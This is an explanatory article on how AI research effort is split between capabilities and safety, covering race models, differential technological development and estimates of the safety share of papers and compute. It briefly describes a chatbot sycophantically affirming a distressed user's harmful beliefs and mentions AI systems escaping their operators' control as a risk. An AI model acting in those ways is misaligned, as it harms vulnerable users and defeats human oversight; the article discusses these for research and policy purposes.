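# Dividing AI research between capabilities and safety

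## What is being divided, and who divides it

The money, computing power, skilled people and time needed for artificial intelligence (AI) research are scarce, so using them for one kind of work usually leaves less for another. Some of the effort goes into capabilities, which means making AI systems able to do more, and some into safety, which means making them less likely to cause harm. The rest goes into the laws and institutions around AI, or into putting existing systems to use. Nobody sets the overall division, which results from separate decisions by companies, governments, foundations, universities and individual researchers. It leans heavily towards capabilities.

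That lean worries many researchers because AI systems could become able to do great damage, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping their operators' control, before anyone knows how to prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts. Nobody knows how much time there is to catch up. According to the Australian Government's summary of the *International AI safety report 2026*, AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Opinions about the worst outcomes also differ widely. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) mentioned single-digit percentage estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from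 AI over the next century, and thought even that low a chance worth preparing for.

### The kinds of work

Frontier companies develop the most capable AI models of their time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan sorts how such a company uses its computers into three categories. The first is capability research, which involves training stronger models and testing better methods, such as when a company trains its next model on several times the data and computing power of the last one. The second is safety research, which makes the models less likely to cause harm. The third is inference, which means running finished models for customers to answer questions or write code.

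Serving customers is one example of a wider category, applications, which covers any use of existing AI systems in fields such as medicine, software and science. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy opened a $293 million call for projects in AI for science, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). Such funding may do a great deal of good without making AI itself stronger or safer.

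Hendrycks and Mazeika list four branches of safety research: robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting hazards, such as functions hidden inside a model), alignment, and systemic safety (reducing risks in the system's surroundings, such as malicious use). Alignment research tries to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. One simple alignment problem is sycophancy. For example, a chatbot may agree with a distressed user's harmful beliefs when it ought to question them. The Singapore Consensus calls for better ways to measure and prevent sycophancy.

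Interpretability research looks inside a model to explain or predict its behaviour. In a network that recognises images, for example, researchers try to work out which visual pattern each "filter", a small component of the network, responds to. A commenter on *A note about differential technological development*, a post by the alignment researcher Nate Soares, points out that this method fails on shallow networks trained only on handwritten digits. In deeper networks trained on a large collection of photographs, most filters make sense to a human. So some interpretability work was not possible until better models existed.

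Governance research studies the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. One example is Gan's paper on whether a regulator who wants more computing power for safety should take it from customers or from capability research. The Singapore Consensus excludes policy research from its scope, but other tallies of "safety" work may include it, so two totals labelled "safety" can differ for that reason alone.

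### Resources that do not convert freely

Money is the easiest of the four to count. Anthropic (2026), the company behind the Claude models, announced in May that it had raised $65 billion. It expected the money to advance safety and interpretability research, expand computing capacity and scale up products. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending in the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, more than the drug company Merck spent on its continuing research. But money has to be exchanged for the other three resources, and how well that works depends on who is spending it.

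Gan quotes an Anthropic filing that describes the company's compute, the computing power used to train, study and run AI systems, as "a single, fungible pool" that managers can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. While a chip is running a safety experiment, it is not training the next model or earning revenue. But the same filing warns that if the company's needs change, it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that suits them poorly.

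Funding is much harder to convert into AI research outside the companies. Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more in the cloud. The compute used for notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing at 3.5 times a year. Companies also keep stronger models in-house than the ones they release, so even a university group with a generous grant needs a company's permission to test how its newest unreleased model behaves. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), groups without industrial computing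 power may still be able to study efficient methods, smaller models and applications, but may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about frontier systems.

Researchers take longer to obtain than chips. A foundation that doubles its interpretability budget will not have twice as many interpretability researchers to fund a month later. It can hire people away from other work, or pay to train new ones and wait. Soares thinks the wait for the most conceptual parts of alignment might, in the worst case, be a generation, because the people who finally understand a problem clearly may be those who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory.

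Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, the inputs are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Well above one, they replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for AI research in two ways. When they measured research compute as a total, the elasticity between compute and researchers was 2.58, so a company short of one could make do with the other. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could afford at close to frontier scale, the estimate fell to −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add almost nothing without extra large experiments. The estimates differ because the price of a frontier-sized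 experiment has risen faster than wages. Which measure is right probably depends on the work, since testing the safety of frontier models takes many large experiments and theoretical research takes few.

AI may change how far compute can substitute for labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks done by human researchers or copies of an AI model, so buying compute is partly buying labour. But the tasks are complements, so the ones only humans can do still limit how much the others contribute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds data as an input and treats compute for experiments, inference and training as separate possible bottlenecks. A budget that lists only total compute may hide a shortage of any of the three.

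Nobody can buy calendar time at all. Extra staff shorten a project only where its parts can proceed side by side.

### Who decides

Frontier companies make the most direct decisions, because they hold the chips and the strongest models. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and Allen and Taufer report that the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from academia. To see how a company divides its research, Hendrycks and Mazeika would look at whether it has a safety team, how many people are on the team, how much compute the team gets and its budget for collecting data. Competition with other companies puts pressure on all of these.

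Governments decide through grants as well as laws, and the form of a grant can matter as much as its subject. In the 2025 fiscal year, the US National Science Foundation's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants and the success rate of applications fell from 26% to 19%. Allen and Taufer read this as more money going to fewer, larger efforts. The Department of Energy call set its first deadline about six weeks after opening, which suits groups that already have a team and an administrative office.

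Foundations have far less money than a frontier company but can pay for work that has no customer. Open Philanthropy, for example, funded the doctoral research of Jonas Sandbrink, whose work on the timing of risky technologies is discussed below. Universities choose whom to hire, what to teach and which machines to buy, and Allen and Taufer suspect that funding increasingly guides these choices. Researchers choose their own topics, though someone who needs grants for promotion has good reason to choose a fundable topic over the one that seems most important. Allen and Taufer raise this as a concern for the field to investigate, based partly on their own experience, and do not claim to have measured it.

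Between these deciders and the finished research lies a layer of infrastructure. The word here means more than buildings and machines. It takes in the funds, compute access, tools, training programmes, audits and rules that steer where effort goes. Each part can shift the division without anyone ordering a researcher to change subject:

- Compute access: the pilot of the US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Access on paper does not spread use evenly. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities took roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines.
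- Tools: a good dataset or benchmark (a standard test) turns a vague aim into a problem that many groups can work on at once, and Hendrycks and Mazeika consider this one of the main ways to steer a field.
- Training and early-career programmes: these determine who is available to hire some years later. One US scheme that gave new computing faculty their first grants is currently inactive.
- Audits and rules: EU law and companies' own commitments require risk assessments before a model's release, and so create demand for people who can carry them out. The Singapore Consensus calls the auditing field immature and asks for secure access to models for outside auditors.

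### Differential technological development

The best-known principle for deliberately making such a division is differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He argued that bans are weak because someone will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and with something like a self-replicating weapon, a single breach could be fatal. But people have some control over how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps over their order, so vaccines and sensors should come before the biological weapons they protect against.

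The same passage counts superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth accelerating. Bostrom granted that it had its own dangers, but thought humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now consider superintelligence protective, and wonders whether people simply classify technologies by what they fear most at the time. Other technologies are also hard to classify. A missile shield, for example, defends a country but also lets it strike first with less fear of retaliation. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, and compares them to door locks, which are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar.

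None of this refutes the principle, but someone has to recheck the label "protective" from time to time, preferably someone other than the people doing the work. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) states the conditions for using the principle more carefully. A funder or government must be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives relative to others. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible, and gives the example of low-emission energy, which governments have pushed forward to limit climate change. An earlier preprint, *Differential technology development* by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, saw merit in treating methods and institutional design as technology too. The broader term "differential progress" covers these, and so includes governance research.

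### Mix and speed

According to the EA Forum's entry on *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered the idea as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. This suggests that a decision-maker can try to change both the mix, meaning the proportion of effort in each kind of work, and the speed of the field as a whole. A funder who persuades ten capability researchers to work on alignment changes the mix. Cheaper chips for every laboratory raise the speed and may leave the mix unchanged.

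Even with the mix of research held fixed, it is hard to say whether faster progress is good. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord imagines every kind of progress happening one year sooner. If humanity's end has a fixed date, set by something like the death of the sun, this replaces one year at today's quality of life with one at the final, presumably higher, quality. But if progress itself brings the end, through some invention that is fatal once discovered, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity gets the same future minus one year. Ord does not say which case applies to us.

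Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster progress across all sectors might lower total risk. Humanity would spend less time at each dangerous level of technology, and richer societies are willing to give up more for safety. One funder's early post on the subject, *Differential technological development*, also started by presuming that progress is good, but asked whether AI might be an exception.

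In practice, it is hard to change the mix of research and the speed of progress separately. In Gan's model, if a company takes compute for safety from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. If it takes the compute from capability research instead, the frontier also slows, but less than proportionally. In the worked example, halving the compute for capability research slows it to about 71% of its original pace. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs exposure to the risks of each model along the way.

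Soares argues against defending a project because it helps alignment more than capabilities. In a deliberately simple example, alignment needs 1,000 person-years of work. Of that, 900 person-years come in five-year pieces that many people can do in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AI with general human-level ability is 26 years away, there is just enough time. Suppose a project immediately completes all 900 parallel person-years but brings that AI forward by two years. The balance between alignment and capabilities work has improved enormously, but the AI now arrives in 24 years, before the 25-year pieces can be finished.

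The numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on how much safety work is sequential. One commenter objected that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering goes much faster with more people, as in wartime. The reply was that alignment is not yet a well-specified engineering problem. Another commenter doubted that a single project shifts the arrival of advanced AI by enough to matter compared with the project's other effects, and asked for an estimate of the shift. Without that estimate, a funder can tell that a project improves the mix of safety and capabilities work but not whether the project helps overall.

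## Why divide research effort deliberately at all

Frontier companies already do some safety research voluntarily, so it is not obvious that a funder or a government should interfere with the amount. The argument for interfering is that companies left to themselves will do too little, and that nobody can make up the shortfall later. This argument has four premises, each needed for a different part of the conclusion.

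### The four premises

Economists would call safety knowledge a public good because people who did not pay for it benefit too. Suppose a company spends a year developing a test that catches models hiding dangerous abilities, and then publishes it. Its rivals can run the test the next month and everyone is safer, but the first company paid for all the salaries and compute. A company that weighs the whole cost against only its own share of the benefit will do less of this work than all the companies would if they could split the cost. This argument is weaker for knowledge that only works on a company's own models, or that it can sell, because the company then has an ordinary commercial reason to pay for it.

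A developer also bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe. A company can lose at most what it is worth, while a pandemic that its model helped to start could kill millions of people who never bought anything from it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a catastrophe wipes out all three competing companies' businesses, so each company counts only a third of the damage that its own speed threatens to do to the industry, and none of the losses outside it. Even a monopolist would be too careless, because it would still ignore those outside losses. The law could correct this if it could make developers pay for everything they destroyed, but no company can pay damages for a catastrophe much larger than itself.

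A company that moves researchers from capabilities to safety will probably release its next model later, and may lose customers and investors to rivals in the meantime. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the result as a collective action problem in which every company invests less in safety than it would like, while their relative positions hardly change. If rivals take advantage of delays, a conscientious company can't solve this simply by raising its own safety budget. The remedy has to bind its rivals too, or the money has to come from someone who isn't competing.

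Finally, some safety work takes years, and extra money later cannot speed it up. Soares gives an extreme, invented example of pieces of alignment theory that take 25 years. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a more ordinary one: the designers of many early internet protocols left out security, and users still face the resulting problems. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development, though it comes from a 1984 report on acquiring aircraft and is only suggestive for AI. If safety work could be sped up, the best plan might be to save the money and spend it once the dangers were easier to see and AI systems could do much of the research.

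If all four premises hold, companies will underinvest in safety, no single company can correct this without losing too much, and waiting makes the problem worse. This does not imply that capability research is bad, or that any particular share for safety is right.

### A race between two companies

An example with made-up numbers shows how competition produces this result. Two companies, A and B, compete for a prize worth $100 billion, and each can be careful or fast. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins 80% of the time. A disaster would destroy the prize for both, and its probability is 10% if both are careful, 30% if one is fast and 50% if both are fast. The table gives each company's expected winnings in billions of dollars.

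| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 45, B: 45 | A: 14, B: 56 |
| **A is fast** | A: 56, B: 14 | A: 25, B: 25 |

A earns more by being fast whether B is careful (56 against 45) or fast (25 against 14). B faces the same choice, so both race and expect 25 each, when they could have had 45 each by both being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The table leaves out the people outside the two companies, who would also suffer in a disaster.

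The dilemma depends on the odds of disaster. If they rise to 50% with one fast company and 70% with two, being fast against a careful rival earns only 40, so each company will stay careful as long as it trusts the other to. Against a fast rival, though, being fast still earns more (15 against 10), so it is stable for both to race or for both to be careful. At 60% and 90%, being careful earns more whatever the rival does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that real competitors face a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that people overestimate the gains from racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Much of that disagreement is about which numbers belong in the payoff table. Two companies that estimate the danger differently could even believe they are playing different games.

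### More competitors, and cheaper compute

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than skimping on precautions. Teams also have a level of enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where they do not mind a rival succeeding, to 1, where they consider it as bad as a disaster.

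In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where e is the enmity between teams. But each of the n teams would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the two effects balance, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers these chances to 0% and 60%. Because less enmity and fewer teams both reduce the risk, the paper recommends building trust and merging teams.

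*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors mean more danger. In its model, companies divide limited resources between safety and speed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Splitting the same total among more companies shifts more of it to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose on average from achieving AGI. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

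This could also explain why company leaders ask for rules that would restrict them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing frontier development to give safety research time to catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead. A company that wants a safer race and one that wants fewer competitors could ask for the same rule, so it is hard to judge their motives from public statements.

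A government might instead try to make compute more expensive. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models companies that buy compute and split it between performance and safety. The effect depends on α, how well safety improves with compute; β, how well performance improves with compute; and θ, how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If a company multiplies all its compute by c, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling compute lowers those odds by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and raises them by about 19% when θ is 0.5. So for identical companies, making compute more expensive improves safety only if θ is greater than α/β.

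Nobody has a good measurement of θ for catastrophic risks, and the many numerical cases used to check the paper's claims are weaker evidence than a proof. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also get a mixed answer. They find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can make the outcome safer when there are few companies, because each has enough to do both capabilities and safety research. Restricting compute is therefore an unreliable substitute for changing how companies use it.

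### What rivals know, and when they hold back

In Armstrong and colleagues' paper, the race surprisingly becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. For two teams with e at 1 and μ at 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if every team knows everyone's. With five teams, the figures are 60%, 67% and 67%. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes just enough risk to stay ahead of the second. If the gap is small, it gives up nearly all its precautions.

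This result depends on the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees winning the race. *Information in risky technology races* reports that in later modelling, public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early and uncertain stages, and warns against trusting any single model, including its own. Gan goes further and considers companies that publish all their capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases are late and incomplete, so they would have a smaller effect.

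Information also matters because companies can react to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking companies that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. The companies face no risk while the leader stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible, and may become more likely the further the leader goes beyond it.

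A company that races gains 1 − g more capability per unit of time than one that keeps pace with safety. Each unit of its own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β (both symbols had different meanings in Jensen and colleagues' model). If both companies race, their profits therefore grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both keep pace with safety. When the hazard, the rate at which disaster arrives, is below that figure, racing is worth the danger to both companies and they cannot sustain a safe pace. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these two values, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company would gain by departing from them alone. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, this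 range runs from 0.5 to 1. In one example from the range, a company that slows down against a rival determined to race gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. It would do better still if both slowed down, but it cannot make its rival do so.

Self-interest can therefore produce restraint, and does so more easily when the danger is greater, safety advances faster or companies are more patient. Secrecy undermines this restraint because, if companies see each other's models only on release, one can build up a lead before the other notices. In the middle range, a long enough delay in noticing can make pacing impossible. Outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research would shorten that delay.

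Two features of the model limit what it can show about dividing effort. Safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies spend, so nobody has to pay for this public good. The companies also care only about their own profits, so they may not slow down until the danger is far above what everyone else would accept.

Gan tries to estimate how much competition matters. In Gan's model, when three companies race, AI takes 18 months to get from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint payoff, it takes 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and treats it as the top of a range. If the risk under racing is 75%, competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap in risk on average, and if it is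 25%, about 44%. The rest comes from companies ignoring harm to one another. But Gan set the strength of competition to make racing companies put half their compute into capability research, so the model cannot show that competition really is that strong.

The models differ on what one company can achieve alone. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit is lost. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find instead that a company that can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course should lead its competitors to slow down too. Rivals have to believe the commitment, so much depends on whether anyone can check it.

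### The case for leaving the division alone

The models mostly treat safety as a cost, but companies also need their products to be safe in order to sell them. Few people would buy a self-driving car that crashed often, even if it otherwise performed well. Jensen and colleagues represent such markets with a low or negative θ, which means that better performance either makes safety no harder to achieve or makes it easier. Commercial pressure then leads companies to fund a good deal of safety research without outside help.

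The market encourages safety work best when harm is frequent, visible and falls on the customer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of addictive recommendation algorithms, which spread widely in a competitive market even though they harmed some of their users. A model that helps one user in ten million to make a weapon may still satisfy all the others. The commercial argument is therefore a good reason not to subsidise work on everyday reliability, but it gives little support for leaving rare catastrophes to the market.

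Capability research can also make AI systems safer directly, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give several examples. Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training a model, improves its robustness as well as its accuracy. A system with a better model of the world is less likely to cause damage by accident, and one that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible steps. Separate safety research is still useful because capability gains don't solve every safety problem. A more intelligent system can also do more harm on purpose, and being knowledgeable and quick-thinking does not make an agent honest. Even where greater capability does improve safety, there can be other ways to improve it. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at detecting anomalies (inputs unlike anything in their training), but researchers have also improved detection without making the classifiers more accurate.

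Another objection is that people learn how to make a technology safe by using it. Use reveals problems that no laboratory test would have found, so holding systems back also holds back safety knowledge. Gan's paper on compute discusses two theoretical studies, one finding that society should adopt a technology gradually if it learns about the risks as time passes, and the other that faster adoption is generally better if it learns from adoption itself. The second is more persuasive for mistakes that people can survive and correct. Gan's models assume that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If none of it did, extra compute for safety would have no benefit, and there would be no case for reserving some.

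Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the most ambitious objection, arguing that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe. In their basic model, each level of technology has its own yearly risk, so the danger from passing through a level is that risk divided by the speed of progress. Suppose humanity has to pass through a range of technology that carries a 1% risk a year. If that takes 50 years, the chance of surviving is about 61%. At double the speed, it is about 78%. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, since any constant yearly risk eventually makes catastrophe nearly certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower there, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

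Richer societies are willing to pay more for safety, which strengthens the argument. Risk can then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In the abstract of a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

But the basic result requires everything that affects risk to speed up together, and they give a counterexample in which only technology does. Risk at time t is the level of technology multiplied by a protective factor, (1 + t)^−2, which shrinks over time regardless of technology. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, risk summed over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If technology alone accelerates, to (1 + t)^1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. A world that spends heavily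 on AI capabilities while alignment research continues at its old pace looks more like this example than like balanced growth.

The conclusion also depends on where the risk comes from. If it comes from developing each new technology rather than from having it, and each step carries a fixed risk, going faster doesn't change the total risk. If hurrying makes each step more dangerous, going faster increases the total risk unless governments respond with enough extra caution. Training a new frontier model could plausibly be a step of either kind. The argument from wealth also assumes that governments choose the best policy, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite work arguing that actual policy falls far short of this.

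Their result is a serious objection to slowing all technology down, but a much weaker one to moving effort from capabilities to safety, the policy that Bostrom called differential technological development. They say that backing vaccines while discouraging technologies for engineering pathogens may reduce the risk of pandemics more than speeding up or slowing down all research. They also support measures to reduce risk when these are well targeted and slow general progress only a little.

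### Does safety research require building frontier models?

Some people accept all of this and still think a company that cares about safety can help most by building frontier models, because good safety research needs the strongest systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied in 2022 that many important and neglected safety problems do not need more advanced models. They added that capability research already attracts plenty of people, so safety researchers can let others do it and then study the results. Some companies want to win the race because they believe their motives are the purest, but Hendrycks and Mazeika called a large and lasting lead "highly dubious". Even if a company could get one, they argued, putting the same resources into safety research might reduce the risk more.

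The first part of this reply now holds only in part, because outsiders need a company's permission to study its strongest models. That is a good argument for giving outside researchers access, but it does not show that the world needs another company training such models, because one frontier model can serve many safety researchers.

In the race models, more competitors usually mean less safety, and a new company at the frontier is one more competitor, whatever its motives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see merit in a cautious public project, but its benefit comes from choosing safety over speed. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute for a company that takes safety much more seriously than its rivals typically makes the race safer, at least if only the winner can cause a disaster. If the company is only somewhat more careful, cheaper compute often makes the race less safe.

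Anthropic trains frontier models while its chief executive calls for slowing frontier development. These positions are consistent in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where a company can prefer a slower race and still gain from racing as long as its rivals race.

That does not settle whether Anthropic should slow down alone. Anthropic could follow Gan and argue that one company's restraint achieves little and the whole industry has to slow down together. A critic could follow Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and answer that rivals should slow down too if they believe one company's commitment.

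Both sides can accept that safety research inside a frontier company is valuable. They disagree about whether it is worth the extra speed the company adds to the race. To judge that, a researcher considering a job there or a donor considering a grant would need to know how much of its staff and compute the company devotes to safety, and how that compares with its rivals.

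## Measuring the current split

Recent estimates put safety at about 2% of all AI papers, 8% of papers at the leading machine learning conferences and 6% of one frontier company's research compute. All three could be right, because they count different work as a share of different totals. No single figure covers the whole field, so estimating the current split requires combining data on papers, company publications, compute, staff and money.

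### Research papers

Papers are the easiest thing to count because they are public. A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (risks from frontier models and misaligned systems), truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

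In absolute numbers, safety papers rose from nine in 2019 to 999 in 2026. Most of the growth came from outside the dedicated safety field. In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available. The 2026 figure is probably a little low, because the search missed roughly one in ten such links.

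A language model that reads only abstracts will make mistakes, but it rarely mistook ordinary papers for safety papers in 2019. It labelled only 0.3% of that year's papers as safety, so it can have mislabelled at most about 0.3% of the ordinary ones. This error may be more common in later years. Once "safety" and "alignment" became fashionable, more authors had a reason to put them in an abstract, so some of the rise in the safety share could be a change in vocabulary.

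For *Still a drop in the bucket*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes data on technology research, chose a much broader definition of AI safety that included security and related concerns. It trained a machine learning model to find articles that fit this definition among hundreds of millions of academic articles. The model found about 45,000 from 2018 to 2023. These made up about 2% of all AI research, even though the yearly number grew by 312% over that period.

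ETO's broader definition gives a smaller share because its total for AI research is broader still. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, the total is about 2.25 million, roughly 40 times the number of conference papers. ETO's safety count is only about 19 times the conference count, so its share is about half the conferences' 4.2%. The conferences attract researchers who work on the methods behind frontier models, while ETO's total also includes many papers that apply AI to other subjects. ETO's data also stop in 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

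Different companies also stand out in the two counts. Robert Bosch, the German engineering company, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles in ETO's newer data, which cover 2019 to 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not. In the conference count, OpenAI researchers appear on 74 safety papers and Anthropic researchers on 51. The conference figure is therefore more useful to readers worried about frontier models, and ETO's to those interested in the safety of AI in cars and factories.

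Both counts miss a lot of research. The conference figure leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears exclusively, so it understates the share of research devoted to safety. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. Companies also keep much of their capability research secret, which makes the measured safety share too high. A paper count also gives the same weight to a student project on a few chips and a project that used thousands.

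### What companies publish

Another way to compare companies is to count their publications. A January 2026 count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. A language model estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, and the count classed items above 50% as safety. A statistical model fitted to the results showed safety's share of publications rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The 90% confidence intervals for the three companies overlapped or nearly did, so the count gives little basis for ranking them.

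The fall at Anthropic surprised the person who made the count, since Anthropic is known as the safety company. But a reader pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where it publishes many safety posts that appear nowhere else. The count has the opposite problem with Google DeepMind, which freely publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models. Those papers lower safety's share of its total without showing how it divides its work on frontier models.

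Even a complete list of publications would be misleading, because companies publish safety work much more readily than the methods that make their models stronger. A company with 100 research projects, ten of them on safety, might publish eight of the safety projects and nine of the other 90. Safety would then make up 47% of its publications but only 10% of its projects. If the company began to share more about its products and published 18 of the other 90, safety's share of publications would fall to 31%, even with no change in what its staff worked on. The trend at Anthropic could have a similar cause.

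Publications are still useful for finding out which safety topics a company works on and what outsiders can build on. Only internal records can show how the company divides its effort between capabilities and safety.

### Compute

Anthropic estimated from its own records that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Compute allocation is one of three measurements that Anthropic proposed in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to let the public follow what happens inside frontier companies.

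Anthropic labelled the work itself, and it defined safety narrowly. Work that improves both safety and capabilities did not count as safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. Anthropic also excluded the compute for safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse of Claude. It therefore calls 6% a conservative estimate. The size of the underestimate depends on how much mixed work there is. If another 10% of research compute went to mixed work, counting half of it as safety would raise the share to 11%, and counting all of it would raise the share to 16%.

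Anthropic also warned that the compute share does not directly measure its overall safety effort, since safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model. So even if safety gets 6% of compute, a much larger share of the researchers could be working on it.

The 6% estimate covers about a week in July, which is too short to show whether that share is typical. The share probably varies from week to week. It would fall during a large training run and rise during a round of safety tests before a release.

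Two news outlets disagree about what a second figure from the same release, about 12%, measures. IT之家 reports that safety took about 12% of the compute used in research done by AI. EconoTimes reports that research done by AI took about 12% of all research compute, which is not a measure of safety work. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discusses limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents. This fits the second reading better, because a company would have to measure that share in order to limit it. Anyone quoting the 12% as a safety share would first need to check which meaning Anthropic intended.

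Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations monitor these figures, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Comparing companies would also require a common method. Chips differ in speed, for example, so a company has to convert chip-hours into a common unit. If safety jobs take up 12% of a company's chip-hours but run on older chips that are a third as fast as the rest, they account for about 4% of its computing.

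### From research compute to all compute

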